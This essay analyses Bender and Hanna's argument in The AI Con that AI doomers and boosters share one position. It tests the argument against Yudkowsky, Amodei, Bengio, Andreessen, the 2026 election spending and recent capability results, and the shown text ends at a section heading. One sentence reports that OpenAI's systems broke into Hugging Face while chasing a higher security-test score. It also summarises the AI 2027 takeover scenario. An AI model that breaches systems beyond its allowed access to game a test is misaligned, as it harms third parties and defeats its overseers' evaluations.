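# Doomers and boosters as two sides of one coin: Emily Bender and Alex Hanna's argument about AI hype

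## Who Bender and Hanna are, and what they mean by hype, doomers and boosters

Emily M. Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, are American critics of the artificial intelligence (AI) industry. Their book *The AI Con* (2025), which grew out of their podcast *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, criticizes two groups: "doomers", who fear that AI will destroy humanity, and "boosters", who promise that it will save humanity. Bender and Hanna argue that these groups, which newspapers and legislators usually treat as opponents, hold nearly the same view. They say both groups assume that a powerful, autonomous AI is coming, and that this makes today's products sound more capable than they are. If they are right, a senator who has listened to a doomer and a booster has heard only one side of the question. Many of the people they describe think the argument is badly wrong.

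### Two researchers and a podcast

Bender is a professor at the University of Washington, where she runs the computational linguistics program. In some of her research, she builds formal grammars of many languages for computers to use. She told Hendrix (2023), in *Your Guides Through the Hellscape of AI Hype*, that she turned to the social effects of language technology around the end of 2016. She is best known as a co-author of the 2021 paper that called large language models "stochastic parrots". A large language model is the part of a chatbot such as ChatGPT that produces text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. According to TIME, she does not consider herself an AI researcher.

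Hanna is director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded. She previously worked on Google's Ethical AI team. Her early research was on social media and protest movements. She later studied the datasets engineers use to build AI systems and the people who label the data.

Bender and Hanna met online in 2020 and wrote two papers with three colleagues. In one, led by Deborah Raji, they used a story from *Sesame Street* to criticize the habit of treating a finite test as a measure of general ability. In the story, the puppet Grover visits a museum of everything and finds, at the end, a door marked "everything else" that opens onto the world.

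Bender and Hanna's podcast, *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, began in a group chat. In April 2022 they were debating with Gebru and another AI researcher, Margaret Mitchell, how to answer AI promotion that was too long to address in a few Twitter posts. Mitchell suggested the method of *Mystery Science Theater 3000*, a television show whose characters watch bad films and talk over them. A few months later Bender found a candidate in "Can Machines Learn How to Behave?", an essay by Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google with an estimated reading time of sixty minutes. Hanna, who knew the show, got the two of them onto the streaming site Twitch that August. They expected to finish the essay in an hour, but it took three sessions, and they continued streaming afterward. In 2023 they began to release the recordings as a podcast, which now has more than 230,000 downloads, according to DAIR's page for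 it.

On the show they read documents closely and check the footnotes, which can turn up real faults. In a Microsoft paper that found "sparks" of general intelligence in the model GPT-4, they noticed a citation to a 1994 letter that, as Hanna told Hendrix, defended claims about race and IQ. The paper's lead author removed the citation, but Bender, who had also complained on Twitter, would not credit the show. The hosts also openly look for the worst material they can find, so the show is better at exposing weak claims about AI than at assessing the strongest ones.

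Bender and Hanna wrote the book in late 2024, at what felt to them like the height of a bubble, and Harper published it in the United States in May 2025. It opens with a Senate forum where the majority leader asked his guests for their odds of AI catastrophe. Later chapters cover work, social services, art, journalism and science, and the sixth of the seven chapters is titled "AI Doomers, AI Boosters, and Why None of That Makes Sense". The late-2024 date matters more for their claims about the technology's limits than for their definitions, which they have hardly changed since.

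### "AI" as a marketing term

Bender and Hanna ask readers to imagine quotation marks around "AI" wherever it appears. They call it a marketing term that refers to no coherent set of technologies. They argue that people use the term when they stand to profit from others believing that their product is like a human being. Calculators are far better than people at arithmetic, but nobody sells them as AI because nobody claims that they are like humans.

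The authors would rather talk about automation, and ask in each case what someone is automating. They divide the products into five kinds:

- decision making, as when a court uses software to help set bail
- classification, as when police match a frame of security footage against driver's license photos
- recommendation, as in the ordering of a social media feed
- transcription and translation, as when a program turns speech into text
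- text and image generation, as in ChatGPT, for which they prefer the name "synthetic media machines"

Using one word for all five helps the seller. If a customer thinks the sharpening tool in a photo program is the same thing as a chatbot that answers questions on any topic, each product gains prestige from the other. The customer may then more readily accept a third product that decides who gets social benefits. Bender and Hanna think chatbots contribute most to this effect, because people who read fluent language can hardly help imagining a mind behind it.

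Bender (2026) writes in an encyclopedia article, *Artificial Intelligence*, that the term has had this use from the start. The computer scientist John McCarthy coined it for a grant proposal. He and his co-applicants wanted a name that would cover a mixed set of problems, appeal to the funder, and distance their work from a neighboring field, cybernetics. Later, when the term was out of fashion, companies that sold speech recognition or machine translation stopped using it. They took it up again in the 2010s, once deep learning (pattern matching with large neural networks) became practical and investors arrived.

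The history is persuasive, but a word can help to sell things and still name something. Bender devotes a section of the same article to AI as a research field, with conferences that go back to 1969. The five kinds also classify uses better than they classify machines. Bender writes that the products under the label are all separate, purpose-built systems. That is true of a chess engine or a speech recognizer, but much less true of a current chatbot, which can translate a letter, transcribe a recording and draw a picture. We also can't judge how capable a particular system is from the word used for it.

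Bender and Hanna approve of some tools sold as AI, such as spell-checkers and software that shows radiologists which parts of a scan need the closest look. They judge a tool by whether its developers gave it a well-defined task, trained it on suitable data and tested it properly.

### What counts as hype

Bender and Hanna define hype as "the aggrandizement of some person, artifact, technology, or technique" that you supposedly must buy or invest in early, for fear of missing out. That fear takes a different form for each audience. Managers hear that competitors will overtake them, teachers that they are failing to prepare their students for work, and students that they will lose jobs to classmates who know the tools. Hype also attracts investment. Bender and Hanna report that venture capitalists put $27.1 billion into AI and machine learning companies in the second quarter of 2024, nearly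 half of all they invested that quarter.

Bender and Hanna argue that all technology hype sells products, but that AI hype also draws on an old cultural fantasy of sentient machines. The fantasy can be pleasant, like the starship computer that makes Captain Picard's tea, or frightening, like HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that turns on its crew. Bender and Hanna count both versions as hype, which lets them group doomers with boosters.

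Under Bender and Hanna's definition, people can produce hype in good faith. They allow that some sellers seem to believe their own marketing, and hold that what matters is whether they can sell the product that way. A doomer's sincerity therefore doesn't rebut the charge of hype. But the definition is about buying and investing, and someone who wants governments to ban a technology is not urging anybody to buy it. Calling a warning hype requires a further premise, that warnings of catastrophe work as advertisements whatever the speaker intends. Bender has asserted this many times, but it is a claim about how audiences react, which a definition can't establish.

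### Doomers, boosters and the words around them

A doomer believes advanced AI may well kill or permanently disempower humanity. A booster expects very large benefits from AI and promotes its rapid adoption. An accelerationist is a booster who also wants developers to move faster and governments to restrict them less.

Most of the other vocabulary comes from the people who worry. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A person's p(doom), pronounced "pee-doom" and written in the notation of probability theory, is their estimate of the chance that AI causes such a catastrophe. It is a personal judgment with no agreed definition, so two people who both answer "10 percent" may have different events and different dates in mind. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the aims that their designers or users intend.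 Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) point out in *Views on AI aren't binary* that the word suggests two well-defined things that only need lining up, when people disagree about whose aims should count. It can also be a euphemism, as when someone calls a biased hiring program "misaligned".

In an October 2025 interview for KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, Bender described doomers both as people with a high p(doom) and as "the people who take that question seriously in the first place". A researcher who puts p(doom) at 2 percent and wants somebody to study the risk fits only the second description, and may not think that powerful AI is near or unavoidable. The broader Bender's definition, the harder it is to show that all doomers share one belief.

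Few people call themselves doomers. Those given the label mostly describe their field as AI safety or alignment, and many consider "doomer" an insult. Bristow and colleagues report the complaint that critics from AI ethics (the research community concerned with bias, surveillance and labor) use pejoratives instead of worked-out arguments. "Booster" is also mainly a critic's word, and the people it describes tend to prefer "optimist". "Accelerationist" is an exception, since the "effective accelerationism" movement chose its own name. According to KQED, Bender and Hanna proudly accept the label "AI hype busters". They dislike "capability deniers", which Gebru had heard people call herself and Bender, and which Hanna described to Hendrix as "a fascinating insult".

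### Where the pairing came from

The idea that alarm can feed hype is older than the debate over chatbots. In *You're Doing It Wrong* (2021), Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, wrote about academics who since at least the 1990s had won grants to study the social problems of one "emerging technology" after another. He said the worst of them "take the sensational claims of boosters and entrepreneurs, flip them", and start to talk about risks (quoted in Belshaw, *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*). Vinsel called the result "criti-hype", meaning criticism that both feeds hype and feeds on it.

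The word "flip" already suggests two sides of a coin. But the charge of criti-hype is fair only if the original claims were inflated, because a critic who repeats an accurate claim about a dangerous technology is giving a warning.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk. The letter referred to "non-human minds" and to losing control of civilization. Bender, Gebru, Mitchell and their co-author Angelina McMillan-Major responded on March 31 with a statement criticizing what they called its fearmongering and AI hype. Three days later, in an interview for Marketplace's *Do we have an AI hype problem?* (2023), Bender was asked about AI that turns evil and takes over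 the world. She called such talk "a large distraction and a sales technique", explaining that a company whose product might become a world-ending monster would seem to have made something very special.

Other writers were reaching the same conclusion. UMBAU's *Don't Believe the (Criti)-hype* applied Vinsel's term to the letter. That spring, New Lines Magazine published *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, which mentions neither Bender nor Hanna. It noted that Musk and the cryptocurrency magnate Sam Bankman-Fried had been among the most vocal in predicting an AI apocalypse, and acknowledged that they might believe it. The coin comparison was therefore in use well before *The AI Con*. Vinsel later interviewed Bender on his podcast (New Books Network, *Emily M. Bender on AI Hype*), but the interview does not show who influenced whom.

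A second open statement, from the Center for AI Safety, followed in May 2023. Hundreds of signatories, many of them industry leaders, ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Journalists began to write about a split between AI ethics and AI safety, and in July Bender published a post on this supposed "schism". In August she and Hanna wrote *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* for Scientific American. In the version the magazine printed the following February, they write that "AI boosters" believe purely on faith that chatbots understand, and that "AI doomers" cite the "junk science" of corporate laboratories to support their fears. They connect the two groups to the same body of evidence but don't yet say that the groups share a position.

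The earliest datable text in which Bender uses "doomer" and "booster" together is a social media thread from late November 2023. The news agency Reuters had reported that, shortly before OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, staff researchers had warned the board of a discovery that might threaten humanity. Bender criticized the report line by line. "AI doomerism is also #AIhype", she wrote, and she told reporters to distrust hype-mongers of the "doomer OR booster variety". She introduced the point "as a quick reminder", so she had very likely made it before.

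By the 2025 KQED interview, she was calling the two camps "two sides of the same coin". Her full claim is that doomers and boosters both believe AI is real, imminent and inevitable, and differ only in the outcome they predict.

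## The claim that doomers and boosters hold one position

Bender and Hanna have stated the claim in more than one way, and the versions attribute different beliefs to doomers. Their book lists four beliefs that doomers and boosters share (p. 138): the development of AI is inevitable, and the resulting technology will be autonomous, powerful and "ultimately beneficial, if we play our cards right". Bender gave KQED only three, that AI is real, imminent and inevitable, and called the two camps' views "the same position with just a different twist at the end".

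Inevitability is the only belief on both lists. The book also says doomers believe that AI will turn out well if people handle it properly, which is a strong claim about people who expect extinction. The interview version omits this claim, so it is easier to defend, but it does less to show that doomers and boosters hold one position. If they don't share the hope of benefit, they still disagree about whether everybody dies, which is a very large difference. Two engineers may agree that a company will build a dam and that it will hold back a lot of water, but if they disagree about whether it will burst, they will give the town below opposite advice.

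Bender has since used a softer version. *A Discussion with Alex Hanna, Author of the AI CON* (2026), an account of a talk in Toronto, quotes Bender saying on the podcast that there is "not a lot of daylight between those two positions". But in September 2026, *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney 2026) reprinted the book's wording for readers frightened by the latest warnings.

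Bender told KQED that companies want people to resign themselves to AI, and she called this "a bid to steal our agency". In her sense, then, calling AI "inevitable" means saying that nobody can stop it. Many safety researchers believe something that sounds similar, that companies will build powerful AI unless somebody stops them. This belief gives legislators a reason to stop the companies, whereas believing that nobody can stop AI would lead them to adapt to it.

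### People in both camps

Bender and Hanna also base their argument on who the doomers are. Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying* quotes them as writing "Scratch a Doomer and find a Booster". They say that nearly all doomers consider AI development "a net good", and that many have made careers of it. Hanna told KQED that the two camps are often the same people, or move in the same circles, and that doomers are not against building AI.

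Her example was *AI 2027*, a scenario that a small forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, published in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over AI research, and in one of the two endings they kill everyone. Hanna said that the lead author "works at OpenAI", but Daniel Kokotajlo had left the company in 2024, saying he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. KQED's transcript is computer-generated, so Hanna may have said "worked". In Bender and Hanna's podcast episode *AGI* (2025), recorded six months before the interview aired, Bender had read out his biography, which calls him a "Former OpenAI researcher". Someone who left OpenAI for that reason is poor evidence that doomers are content to build AI. In the same episode, Hanna mentioned "stop AI" posters near a coffee shop in West Oakland and joked that about ten nerds come to the protests, but those protesters do oppose building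 AI.

Better examples appeared the following summer. In July 2026, employees of AI companies signed the petition "Pacing the Frontier". One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI's technical staff, compared the coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said that survival depended on coordinating to slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) also reports that Sam Altman, a leading advocate of acceleration, had begun to say that developers might have to pace their work. OpenAI's systems had just broken into another company, Hugging Face, while trying to score higher on a security test.

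The overlap is real, then, but some people leave it. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Joe Benton explains his move from Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, to METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI companies' safety. He thinks humanity may not survive AI systems smarter than any person.

Working in the AI industry can distort what people believe about it. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make deep learning possible, writes in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) that he fell into "motivated reasoning", believing whatever let him continue with work he loved. But the overlap would support Bender and Hanna's suspicion only if a career in AI pushed people toward alarm, and Bengio's career led him to play down the danger.

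### Four hard cases

The table sets the beliefs from both wordings against the views of five prominent people, two of whom wrote a book together.

| | Inevitable (both wordings) | Autonomous and powerful (book) | Good if handled well (book) | Imminent (interview) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares | No; they want a treaty to stop it | Yes | Only after a long halt | Possibly; they give no date |
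| Dario Amodei | Largely; he calls a pause infeasible | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yoshua Bengio | No; he says it depends on choices made now | Yes | Yes, if developers build it differently | Sooner than he once thought |
| Marc Andreessen | No; he fears that regulation will hold it back | Powerful, but under human control | Yes, and he sees little need for caution | Yes; he thinks it has begun |

Yudkowsky and Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, do not treat superhuman AI as inevitable. The title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional, and they want governments to agree to ban building such AI. They come closer to the view that it would be beneficial, since their institute has said it wants humanity to build such systems someday, once people know how to do so safely.

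In an Atlantic article discussed by Religion News Service, the science writer Adam Becker argues that their book shares the "fantasy of oversimplified technological salvation" that chief executives preach. The institute's long-term hopes give his argument some support. But the pair are hardly promoting a technology they would have the world do without for decades.

Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is the example that best fits Bender and Hanna's argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) predicted that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years, and also asked developers to slow down. He observed that his company's warnings get it accused of hype and "doomerism". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" and wrote that "with the right choices" people could make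 the risks very small. This closely matches the sentence in *The AI Con*, with "the right choices" in place of its phrase about cards.

In the November essay, Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he explains that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. No incident forced the decision. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

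The forecasters at the AI Futures Project were less impressed. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland reports that their model gives a median delay of two to three days in the arrival of dangerous capabilities, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The delay is so small because Anthropic postponed one training run but continued its research. Lifland expected more from another promise in the essay, to wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using a new model to improve its successors. He estimates that if Anthropic continued that practice while AI took over AI research, full automation of the research would come about two weeks later.

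A delay of two or three days doesn't show that Amodei is insincere, but it suggests that he expects to build the thing he warns about. The political scientist Dave Karpf (2026), in *...Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already remarked that Amodei was very concerned, but not enough to delay Anthropic's public share sale. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who is on the safety side, finds it frustrating in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei keeps asserting that AI will turn out great if everyone does their job, and hardly argues for it. Mowshowitz is objecting to a belief that *The AI Con* attributes to nearly all doomers.

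Bengio agrees with Amodei about the danger but draws a different practical conclusion. He leads a nonprofit that is trying to design safer AI, so he thinks some form of the technology could be good. But in October 2026 he urged researchers who care about safety to leave the leading companies. In a speech to the UN Security Council two weeks earlier, he described companies that admit to catastrophic risks and then plead that they are locked in a race. He said that humanity had managed catastrophic risks before and that today's choices would shape generations. Bender also complains about companies that present their own decisions as inevitable.

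Andreessen, a venture capitalist and a founder of Andreessen Horowitz, is a clear booster, but he too does not hold the full belief that the book attributes to both camps. In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, he describes AI as code that people build, own and control, and he dismisses the idea that it might develop its own aims as superstition. He therefore rejects the autonomy that the book includes in the shared belief. He also spends heavily to keep governments from slowing AI, so he does not behave as though it were inevitable.

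Only Amodei, among these people, holds every view on both lists. The claim that doomers and boosters are two sides of one coin describes executives who build AI while warning about it, and the description matters because those executives are powerful. It fits the campaigners for a halt badly and doesn't fit Andreessen well either.

### Preparing for something that may not happen

Bender and Hanna extend the claim to safety researchers in general, arguing that the idea of alignment assumes AI development is inevitable, a premise they fundamentally disagree with. A hostile review, *"The AI Con" Con*, replies that you can see value in a plan for bioweapons without believing that anyone is bound to develop them. This seems right, since an alignment researcher needs to believe only that powerful AI is likely enough to be worth preparing for.

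The review also quotes the book's reasons for rejecting inevitability: what companies now sell as AI does not work for most people on earth, nobody has a precise definition of AI, there is no solid evidence that research is on a path toward it, and mass automation is socially undesirable. Most of these are reasons to doubt that powerful AI is coming at all, which is a separate dispute about capability. The last is a reason to try to stop it, and a campaigner for a halt could fully agree with it, but it is not evidence about whether people will succeed.

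The *AI 2027* group is a useful test, because Bender and Hanna devoted an episode to its scenario as an example of presenting AI as inevitable. Yet one of the scenario's two endings is a slowdown. The group has since proposed an international agreement to slow development, and the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* discusses rules that the United States could adopt on its own. Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, writes that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks failed and China were determined to race, he would have the United States resume, as slowly as it could without losing. That fallback does treat AI as somewhat inevitable, since it assumes that nobody could stop a determined rival, but it is his second choice.

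Bender and Hanna could answer that even people who want a halt believe powerful AI would arrive without one. They do share that belief with boosters, but it might be correct, and sharing it doesn't mean the two groups hold one position. In June 1945, before anyone had tested an atomic bomb, a group of scientists in Chicago urged the US government not to use it on Japan without warning. They and the officials who favored using it agreed that it would probably work, but disagreed about what to do with it.

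Nathalie Maréchal, a technology policy researcher at Northeastern University, rejects comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons. As a guest on Bender and Hanna's podcast episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (2026), she pointed out that nuclear weapons exist and have been tested, while nobody has built a sentient superintelligence. She added that everyone who discusses nuclear weapons understands that humans decide what happens to them. Before the first test in 1945, scientists had no tested bomb either, but very good physics gave them grounds to expect one to work. Her reply therefore depends on whether doomers have comparable grounds for expecting powerful AI, because if they do, they aren't at fault for sharing that premise with boosters.

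### Baptists, bootleggers and the 2026 elections

Accelerationists object from the other direction, because they regard doomers as opponents who want to restrict a technology that could save lives. Ben Goertzel, who has worked for decades toward artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most kinds of thinking), calls the thesis of Yudkowsky's book "extremely incorrect". He also criticizes Amodei in the title of his essay *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (2026). Goertzel is responding to Yudkowsky and Amodei rather than to Bender and Hanna, and Andreessen's essay appeared two years before *The AI Con*, so their objections bear on the coin claim only indirectly.

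Andreessen does offer a rival explanation of why companies repeat the doomers' warnings. He borrows it from the economist Bruce Yandle, who noticed that two groups supported laws against selling alcohol. Baptists thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers made money when legal sellers had to close. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists sincerely fear an AI disaster, and the bootleggers are executives who expect regulation to protect them from start-ups and free, openly published models.

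Bender and Hanna also divide the people who sign warnings into sincere believers and people running a con, but they disagree with Andreessen about the con's purpose. He thinks companies want regulation to keep out competitors, while they think companies warn of danger to make their products sound powerful. If he is right, companies should support strict rules when a legislature proposes them, whereas if Bender and Hanna are right, companies should talk about danger and then resist any rules that would burden them.

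The two leading companies have behaved differently. Amodei has asked for mandatory testing and for the government to have the power to block the release of dangerous models. That fits Andreessen's account, but it also fits the simpler possibility that Amodei is sincere. Altman asked the US Senate in 2023 for an agency to license powerful models. Two years later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen were both helping to fund a campaign for light regulation. That looks more like what Bender and Hanna would expect.

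The campaign belongs to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. It wants a single set of national AI rules to override state laws. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Alina Maria Stan, 2026). The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Amodei personally gave Public First $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Matt Sledge, 2026). Anthropic has also given millions to an associated nonprofit, on the condition that none of the money go to elections.

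AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections. The two networks, Leading the Future and Public First, fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the state's AI safety law and was running in a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Sledge, working from federal records a week before Stan, put the total for that race at $21.3 million, about two fifths of what the networks spent on all the primaries.

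People rarely spend that much to defeat an ally. Whatever beliefs the camps share, they disagree about who should write the rules and how strict the rules should be. But this was largely a fight inside the industry, which is roughly how Bender and Hanna would describe it. One network's largest donors include the president of OpenAI, and OpenAI's main competitor backs the other. Stronger safeguards also fall far short of a halt.

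Maréchal had raised the conflict on the podcast in May, while explaining how Senator Bernie Sanders had come to share the doomers' fears. She said that doomers and effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to find the best ways to do good, many of whom worry about AI) were "beefing with the tech right" and spending heavily on primaries. She thought progressives in Washington were wrong to treat them as allies just because they shared an opponent. Bender answered that following the money would show that neither side represented most people's interests.

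Bender may well be right, but her answer differs from the book's claim, because it accepts that doomers and boosters really disagree and objects to both. Two oil companies suing each other may both ignore the people who live beside their wells, but that wouldn't mean they agree about anything. DAIR took the same position after the election, when it wrote in its notes for the podcast's November 16 episode that voters had rejected AI boosters and that leading Democrats had responded by moving closer to the tech industry and to "AI safety" grifters.

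## The claim that both camps overstate what AI can do

Bender and Hanna think that doomers and boosters both exaggerate what AI can do. The back cover of the British edition of their book has short answers to four questions: whether AI will take over the world ("no"), whether scientists have made a living thing with thoughts of its own ("they wish"), whether AI will take everybody's job ("LOL"), and whether computers are about to outdo people at everything ("definitely not").

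This is funny, but it runs together claims that need different evidence. The book makes at least three:

- Current AI systems are weak, and do much less than their sellers promise.
- AI research is not on a path to general or autonomous capability.
- The evidence for the doomers' scenarios is "thin", and the authors would "say even nonexistent" (p. 156).

None of these three claims follows from the others. A weak system may improve quickly, and a very capable one may never threaten anybody. Bender and Hanna finished writing in late 2024, and later developments bear on each claim very differently.

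### Form without meaning

A reviewer for Eye magazine observed that much of the book's case depends on separating language from thinking. In pretraining, a large language model predicts the next word in an enormous number of passages, and training adjusts it to improve those predictions. A child learns "dog" with a dog in the room, but the model learns only which words tend to appear near "dog". Bender concludes that the model has the forms of language without the meaning.

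In a 2020 paper, Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller illustrated this with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two castaways on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. The octopus taps the cable and, though it has never seen the surface, learns which messages usually follow which. It then cuts the cable and begins answering in place of one castaway. It handles small talk well, but when a bear attacks the other castaway, who asks how to make a weapon from sticks, the octopus can't help because it knows nothing about bears or sticks.

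Bender's 2021 paper describes a language model as a "stochastic parrot". "Stochastic" means governed by chance, and the parrot strings together word forms according to how often they occur together. In their book, Bender and Hanna call ChatGPT "nothing more than souped-up autocomplete". To show how easily people imagine a mind behind the words, they describe ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum built at MIT in the 1960s. It mostly turned its users' remarks into questions, and Weizenbaum was alarmed at how readily people treated it as an agent.

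Bender and Hanna also point out that general intelligence has no accepted definition, so nobody can show that AI research is approaching it.

### Objections to the parrot argument

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog attacks both arguments in the review *"The AI Con" Con*. On definitions, he replies that people can't define "explosion" precisely either, but explosions still happen. He adds that it wouldn't help a murder suspect to tell the court that philosophers disagree about what murder is.

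He is right that a thing can have a property nobody has defined. Bender and Hanna could make the better argument that nobody can measure progress toward general intelligence without a definition of it. But then they also couldn't claim that research is not on the path to it. Both sides would do better to ask about particular abilities.

His more damaging objection is that Bender and Hanna consider only text prediction and ignore reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. In one common version, engineers give the model problems whose answers a program can check, such as a calculation with a known result. The model tries each problem many times, and training makes whatever led to correct answers more likely. Text counts as good at this stage if it reaches the right answer, whether or not it resembles anything a person has written.

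Eryk Salvaggio, an artist and researcher whose work Bender and Hanna recommend, accepts in Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* that models are "no longer limited to parroting patterns derived from training data". He still thinks they are parrots, because they still produce one word after another, and he calls a large group of them a "stochastic flock". But he also writes that agents (models set up to carry out tasks on their own) do succeed at their tasks, so he keeps the claim about meaning but no longer expects the models to fail.

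Bentham's Bulldog also argues that human brains learn by association, so the parrot argument would prove that people don't think. Bender and Hanna respond to comparisons between people and machines mostly on moral grounds. They trace them to Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, who wrote in 1956, when the field was seeking military money, that human beings are very complicated machines. They write in their book that such comparisons devalue people, especially those already treated as less than human. When the journalist Robert Wright pressed Bender on how she could know that AI is not conscious, she replied that she does not talk with people who won't take her humanity as given.

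Refusing that is reasonable, but it leaves open what the machines can do. More recent replies have been brief. In November 2026, according to DAIR's notes, the podcast hosts used "Fresh AI Hell", their segment for things they deplore, to report the news that the economist Daron Acemoglu had rejected the "stochastic parrots" framing.

Brad DeLong, an economist and a friendlier critic, had already complained about a discussion of the book that he attended at Berkeley in October 2025. In DeLong (2025), *Notes on the Berkeley "The AI Con" Book Launch Event*, he says the panel agreed on what AI is not but hardly discussed what it is. He loves the podcast and calls the pairing of doomers and boosters one of the great things about the book, and he doesn't believe that anybody is building a digital god. But he finds it astonishing that chatbots can do so much with old statistical methods, and calling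 them "just" statistics doesn't explain that.

### What the systems did in 2026

Mathematics is a good test of whether current AI systems are weak, because other people can check the answers. One result from 2026 concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. For example, one map turns (x, y) into (x, y + x²). A second map, which turns (x, y) into (x, y − x²), undoes it.

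The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much the map stretches or squashes space around each point. In the example it equals 1 everywhere. The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, was that whenever this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The counterexample meets the condition but sends different points to the same place, so no map can undo it.

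The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify, so nobody has to trust Anthropic that it is correct. He also noted that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it. The model can't have been repeating an answer from its training data, because nobody had found a counterexample before.

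It was not the only success. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder, a writer on the forum LessWrong, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in six months during a wave of AI results, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. Counterexamples made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, a slightly smaller share than in recent human work.

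Bender has answered some of this. *「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな* (Gebru and Bender, 2026), a September opinion piece warning readers not to fall for AI companies' hype about superintelligence, argued that the summer's mathematical results were less novel than they looked. The notes to Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *Manifesting the End of Tech Bro Manifestos* (2026) link to a statement by Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, under the description "OpenAI trying to take credit for his work". Disputes over credit matter, because a company that exaggerates its part in a proof is producing hype in Bender and Hanna's sense, but they don't explain away a counterexample that nobody had found in more than eighty years.

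Bender has a better defense. Mathematics depends on form more than any other subject does, since anyone can check a proof by following rules about symbols, without knowing about anything in the physical world. A model might therefore do excellent mathematics and still have no access to meaning. This defense would preserve her claim about meaning, but she could no longer infer from that claim that the systems are weak.

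The Remote Labor Index tests more ordinary work. It gives AI agents real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and measures how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 percent, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and another Claude model had each scored about 21 percent. Even the best system still fell short on most projects, but its success rate was about sixteen times that of the best agent a year earlier.

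Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, tried six recent models on tasks from their own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that no model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its staff on any task. On research, the models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

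Epoch's result supports Bender and Hanna in one respect. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 score about the same on Epoch's index of standard tests, but Astra scored 17 points lower than Fable on the group's real work. Bender and Hanna had described this problem with Grover's museum, where a finite collection of tests stands in for everything else. Still, souped-up autocomplete is a poor description of what the models did. Astra averaged 65 percent against a standard set for professional researchers, and two Claude models analyzed a data center as well as a contractor would.

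The claim that current systems are weak therefore no longer holds, at least as a general statement about the technology. Bender and Hanna can still say that particular products don't live up to their advertising, because sellers can exaggerate what even a better machine does. They can also say, as the book does, that AI doesn't help most people on earth, which is a claim about who benefits. Bentham's Bulldog is wrong to see a contradiction in their claims that AI writes badly and that it will replace writers, since an employer can replace a good writer with a worse program if the program is cheap enough.

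### Whether research is on a path to something more

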